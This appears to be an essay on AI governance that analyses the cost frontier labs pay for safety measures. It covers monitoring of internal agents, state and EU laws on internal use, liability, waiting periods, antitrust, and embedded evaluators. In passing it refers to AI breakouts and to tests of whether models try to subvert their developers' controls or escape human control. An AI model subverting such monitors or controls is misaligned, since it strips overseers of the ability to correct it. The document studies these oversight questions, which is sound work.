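Competition is only one reason a lab might be unwilling to give up some of its AI's usefulness for safety. Redwood Research distinguishes two situations. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the beliefs and values of someone concerned about safety but has to move quickly, for example because it thinks a less careful rival would do great harm by catching up. In the other situation, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks and does only what employees or outsiders can make it do.

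The size of a rushed reasonable developer's lead largely determines how much it can slow down for safety. Suppose its rival is a year behind, both move at the same speed, and the developer wants to be at least six months ahead in two years. It can accept six months of delay over that period, a 25% slowdown. If the rival is only one month behind and the developer wants to keep half of that lead, it can slow down by about 2%. Redwood Research draws the uncomfortable conclusion that capability research can let such a developer slow down more for safety, although the effect is weaker when rivals quickly learn what it has discovered.

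A developer with limited political will might use a longer lead to build more products. Pressure changes its behaviour, but the effect depends on who applies it. Employees who threaten to quit can ask for the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost, and they can see whether the company keeps its word. Regulators, outside assessors and the public know less, so a company that wants to satisfy them may choose measures that are easy to show over ones that work better. It is misleading to think of such a company as having a fixed safety budget, because money it saves on one measure won't necessarily go to another.

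The superalignment team's history looks more like limited political will. OpenAI had announced the budget itself, and the team's access to compute depended on its leaders' influence. The decision to hold back Astra looks more like that of a rushed but reasonable developer, since it followed a test result and the model hadn't yet harmed anyone. But the company also had to reassure departing staff and answer for a public incident, and both kinds of developer would probably have paused under that pressure. Their behaviour would differ more without it, when a lab has a comfortable lead and its alignment team asks for more chips.

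## Can laws and agreements change who pays?

A lab that slows its own research for safety loses ground to rivals that don't. If a law or an agreement slows every lab equally, none of them gains on the others, and the safety measure becomes easier to accept.

Suppose Lab A is six months ahead of Lab B, and a set of internal safeguards slows research by 10%. After two years, measured in months of research at full speed, the labs have reached these positions:

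| Who uses the safeguards | Lab A | Lab B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Only A | 27.6 | 24 | 3.6 |
| Both labs | 27.6 | 21.6 | 6 |

B catches up after five years if only A uses the safeguards, but A keeps its lead if both labs use them. Each lab then takes almost 27 months to do what would have been two years of work, and everyone waiting for better AI shares that delay. When every lab has the same extra cost, they can also pass some of it on to customers by charging more, which a lab that pays alone can't easily do.

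The arrangement fails if an important rival stays outside it. If a foreign lab starts level with B and ignores the rule, then after two years A leads that lab by only 3.6 months, the same as if A had acted alone, and B is 2.4 months behind it.

A lab can also cheat, since outsiders can't see whether it monitors its research agents. If B applies the safeguards to only half of its research, it gains 1.2 months on A over two years. Even if B is honest, A may suspect it of cheating and cheat too.

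If inspectors rarely catch violations, a lab can save money by skipping safeguards unless the fine is very large. For example, if safeguards cost a lab $200 million a year and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of catching a lab that skips them, the fine has to exceed $2 billion before skipping them loses money on average.

### Why regulators see so little

Regulators can learn about a product without its developer's cooperation, because users report faults, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system produces none of this information, so a regulator may not know that it exists. An agency may also need to know what a system can do before it has the authority to demand that information.

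A product also has a release date, when a regulator can require a test. An internal model may move gradually from experiments into daily work. Its developer can retrain it every day, give it new tools and make variants of it for different jobs. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January and changes it daily throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria.

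The line between research and deployment is also hard to draw. An agent that writes a lab's code is both doing useful work and helping to develop its successor. A broad exemption for research would cover some of the riskiest internal uses, but having no exemption would burden harmless experiments.

Regulators in other industries have dealt with similar difficulties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a drug on people.

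### What three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its original timetable let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. A Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can meet those duties. Kwon and Casper describe the requirements as they stood in January 2026:

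| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use | Same | Developers give regulators a high-level description of their processes |
| Review of risks | Before a company releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside | Same | Throughout the model's life, with updates after material changes |
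| Regular reports | Confidential summary of internal risks every quarter | Same | Detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act also makes large developers register with New York every two years, which identifies the developers but not the systems they run. SB 53 has no register, but it requires an anonymous channel for employees who work on these risks to raise concerns.

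Neither state law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that 50 researchers trying a model for a month is still testing. The quarterly reports are summaries that leave out the underlying test data, and neither state has a way to verify them.

The EU rules cover internal use less directly. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", and it treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as being on the market. Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that labs use internally, although nobody has tested this. They also say that regulators would mainly see the high-level framework for these models, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. These two readings are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal system counts as putting it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

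The Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A model trained to deceive so that alignment researchers can study it would probably qualify. A general research agent that also helps build the next commercial model should not, so the exemption would rarely cover the agents that labs now use for both alignment and capability research.

None of the duties that Kwon and Casper list in these laws requires a company to monitor a given share of internal work, spend a minimum amount on alignment or wait before using a new model. The laws mainly require companies to assess and report risks, which takes staff time but does little to equalise the larger taxes, such as OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal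 ones. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, with its rules for models like Astra, can impose a far larger tax on the company.

Kwon and Casper suggest that a regulator could penalize a company whose internal systems break the rules by restricting external deployment until the company shows that those systems comply. A lab that earns $3 billion a month from its models would have a strong reason to pay for monitors that no customer sees, although the regulator would first have to detect the violation.

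### Inspectors, liability and waiting periods

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would affect internal costs most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

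Liability moves the cost of an accident from the victim to the lab. Suppose a breakout would cost other companies $50 million, and better monitoring would reduce its yearly probability from 10% to 2%. Monitoring then prevents $4 million of expected damage a year. The lab saves that money only if it is liable. Without liability, it benefits only by avoiding harm to its own business and reputation, so it will tend to monitor too little.

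Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. In Gan's model, the path from automated coding to superhuman AI also takes 18 months, so if the draft passed at the start of that period, those measures would take effect at the end.

Amodei proposed a different kind of burden in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training, the plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and under this plan a lab could keep working with its older models. The cost of waiting, like that of an internal review, depends on how much faster the new model would make research:

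days lost = days waited × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model would make research 25% faster, the lab loses 12 to 18 days of progress by waiting 60 to 90 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the lab loses 30 to 45 days.

A waiting period is easier for an inspector to check than a rule about monitoring, because it depends on a date rather than on the quality of a monitor. But someone has to decide what counts as "much stronger". A lab that improves a model a little every day might never trigger the wait, as in the example of the system that changed throughout February. Someone also has to decide whether the lab could use the new model for alignment research during the wait. Allowing this would give alignment research a head start, at the risk of relying on a model that nobody has finished testing.

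### Capture and collusion

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that an established company wants rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself. Fixed costs can have this effect. If outside evaluation and legal compliance cost $15 million a year, they would take up 15% of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million, but would equal less than 0.1% of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its second-quarter rate.

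Lawmakers can limit the problem by exempting small companies. The internal-use duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, for example, apply only to large developers. A monitoring requirement also costs roughly in proportion to the inference a company runs, so it is less of a barrier than a fixed fee. The objection is stronger against rules that slow everyone equally. In the two-lab example, the leader keeps its six-month lead, which it might otherwise have lost to a rival with a better idea. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in a shared slowdown, whether or not the slowdown is good policy.

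Labs could try to agree among themselves without waiting for Congress, but a deal between competitors to do less research looks much like a cartel's deal to limit output, whatever its purpose. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

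The subscribers have a point that a joint slowdown would burden customers, who would have weaker models for longer. But the companies' public statements may not amount to an agreement, since each company could have its own reasons for supporting a slowdown. A statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making promises to each other. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could at least clarify whether labs may compare monitoring methods or agree on a common waiting period.

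### Evaluators inside the labs

Laws and agreements both need someone to check what happens inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face happen much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses.

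In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. This was a large change from METR's earlier review of Anthropic's August risk report. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal version of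 the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't redact anything.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

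Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

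The salaries are a small expense for a large lab. Six people working for four months cost $1 million at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer. But at the pace assumed earlier for reviewers, they would read only about 18,000 of the 16 million trajectories that OpenAI's agents might produce in that time. The evaluators therefore need AI models to do most of the reading, and running those models can cost more than the salaries.

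METR reportedly estimated in an October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments that model use would cost about $400,000 for a six-day investigation and more than $10 million for a two-month one. At the six-day investigation's daily rate, two months would cost about $4 million, so the longer investigation would evidently use models more intensively. Even $10 million is about 0.2% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Platformer reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating the Hugging Face attack and produced a 91-page report. If each earned $500,000 a year, their time cost roughly $40,000, compared with the $400,000 estimated for six days of model use.

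A lab may worry more about its secrets than about these sums. Anthropic said that the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment of its research speed could have helped other developers move faster. This makes a shared slowdown harder, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. Evaluators can see the details and publish only a verdict, but then the rival has to trust the evaluators.

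Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and METR works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would at least answer the last objection, because a company couldn't dismiss them after an unwelcome finding. But the government would have to recruit people with the same rare skills, while METR's staff are already working at both companies.

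Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has the more basic worry that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. This makes it hard to certify that a lab is safe, but for a shared safety tax, Lab A only needs to know that Lab B runs its monitors and waits the agreed number of days. Evaluators could confirm this from computer logs, provided Lab B doesn't choose which logs they see.
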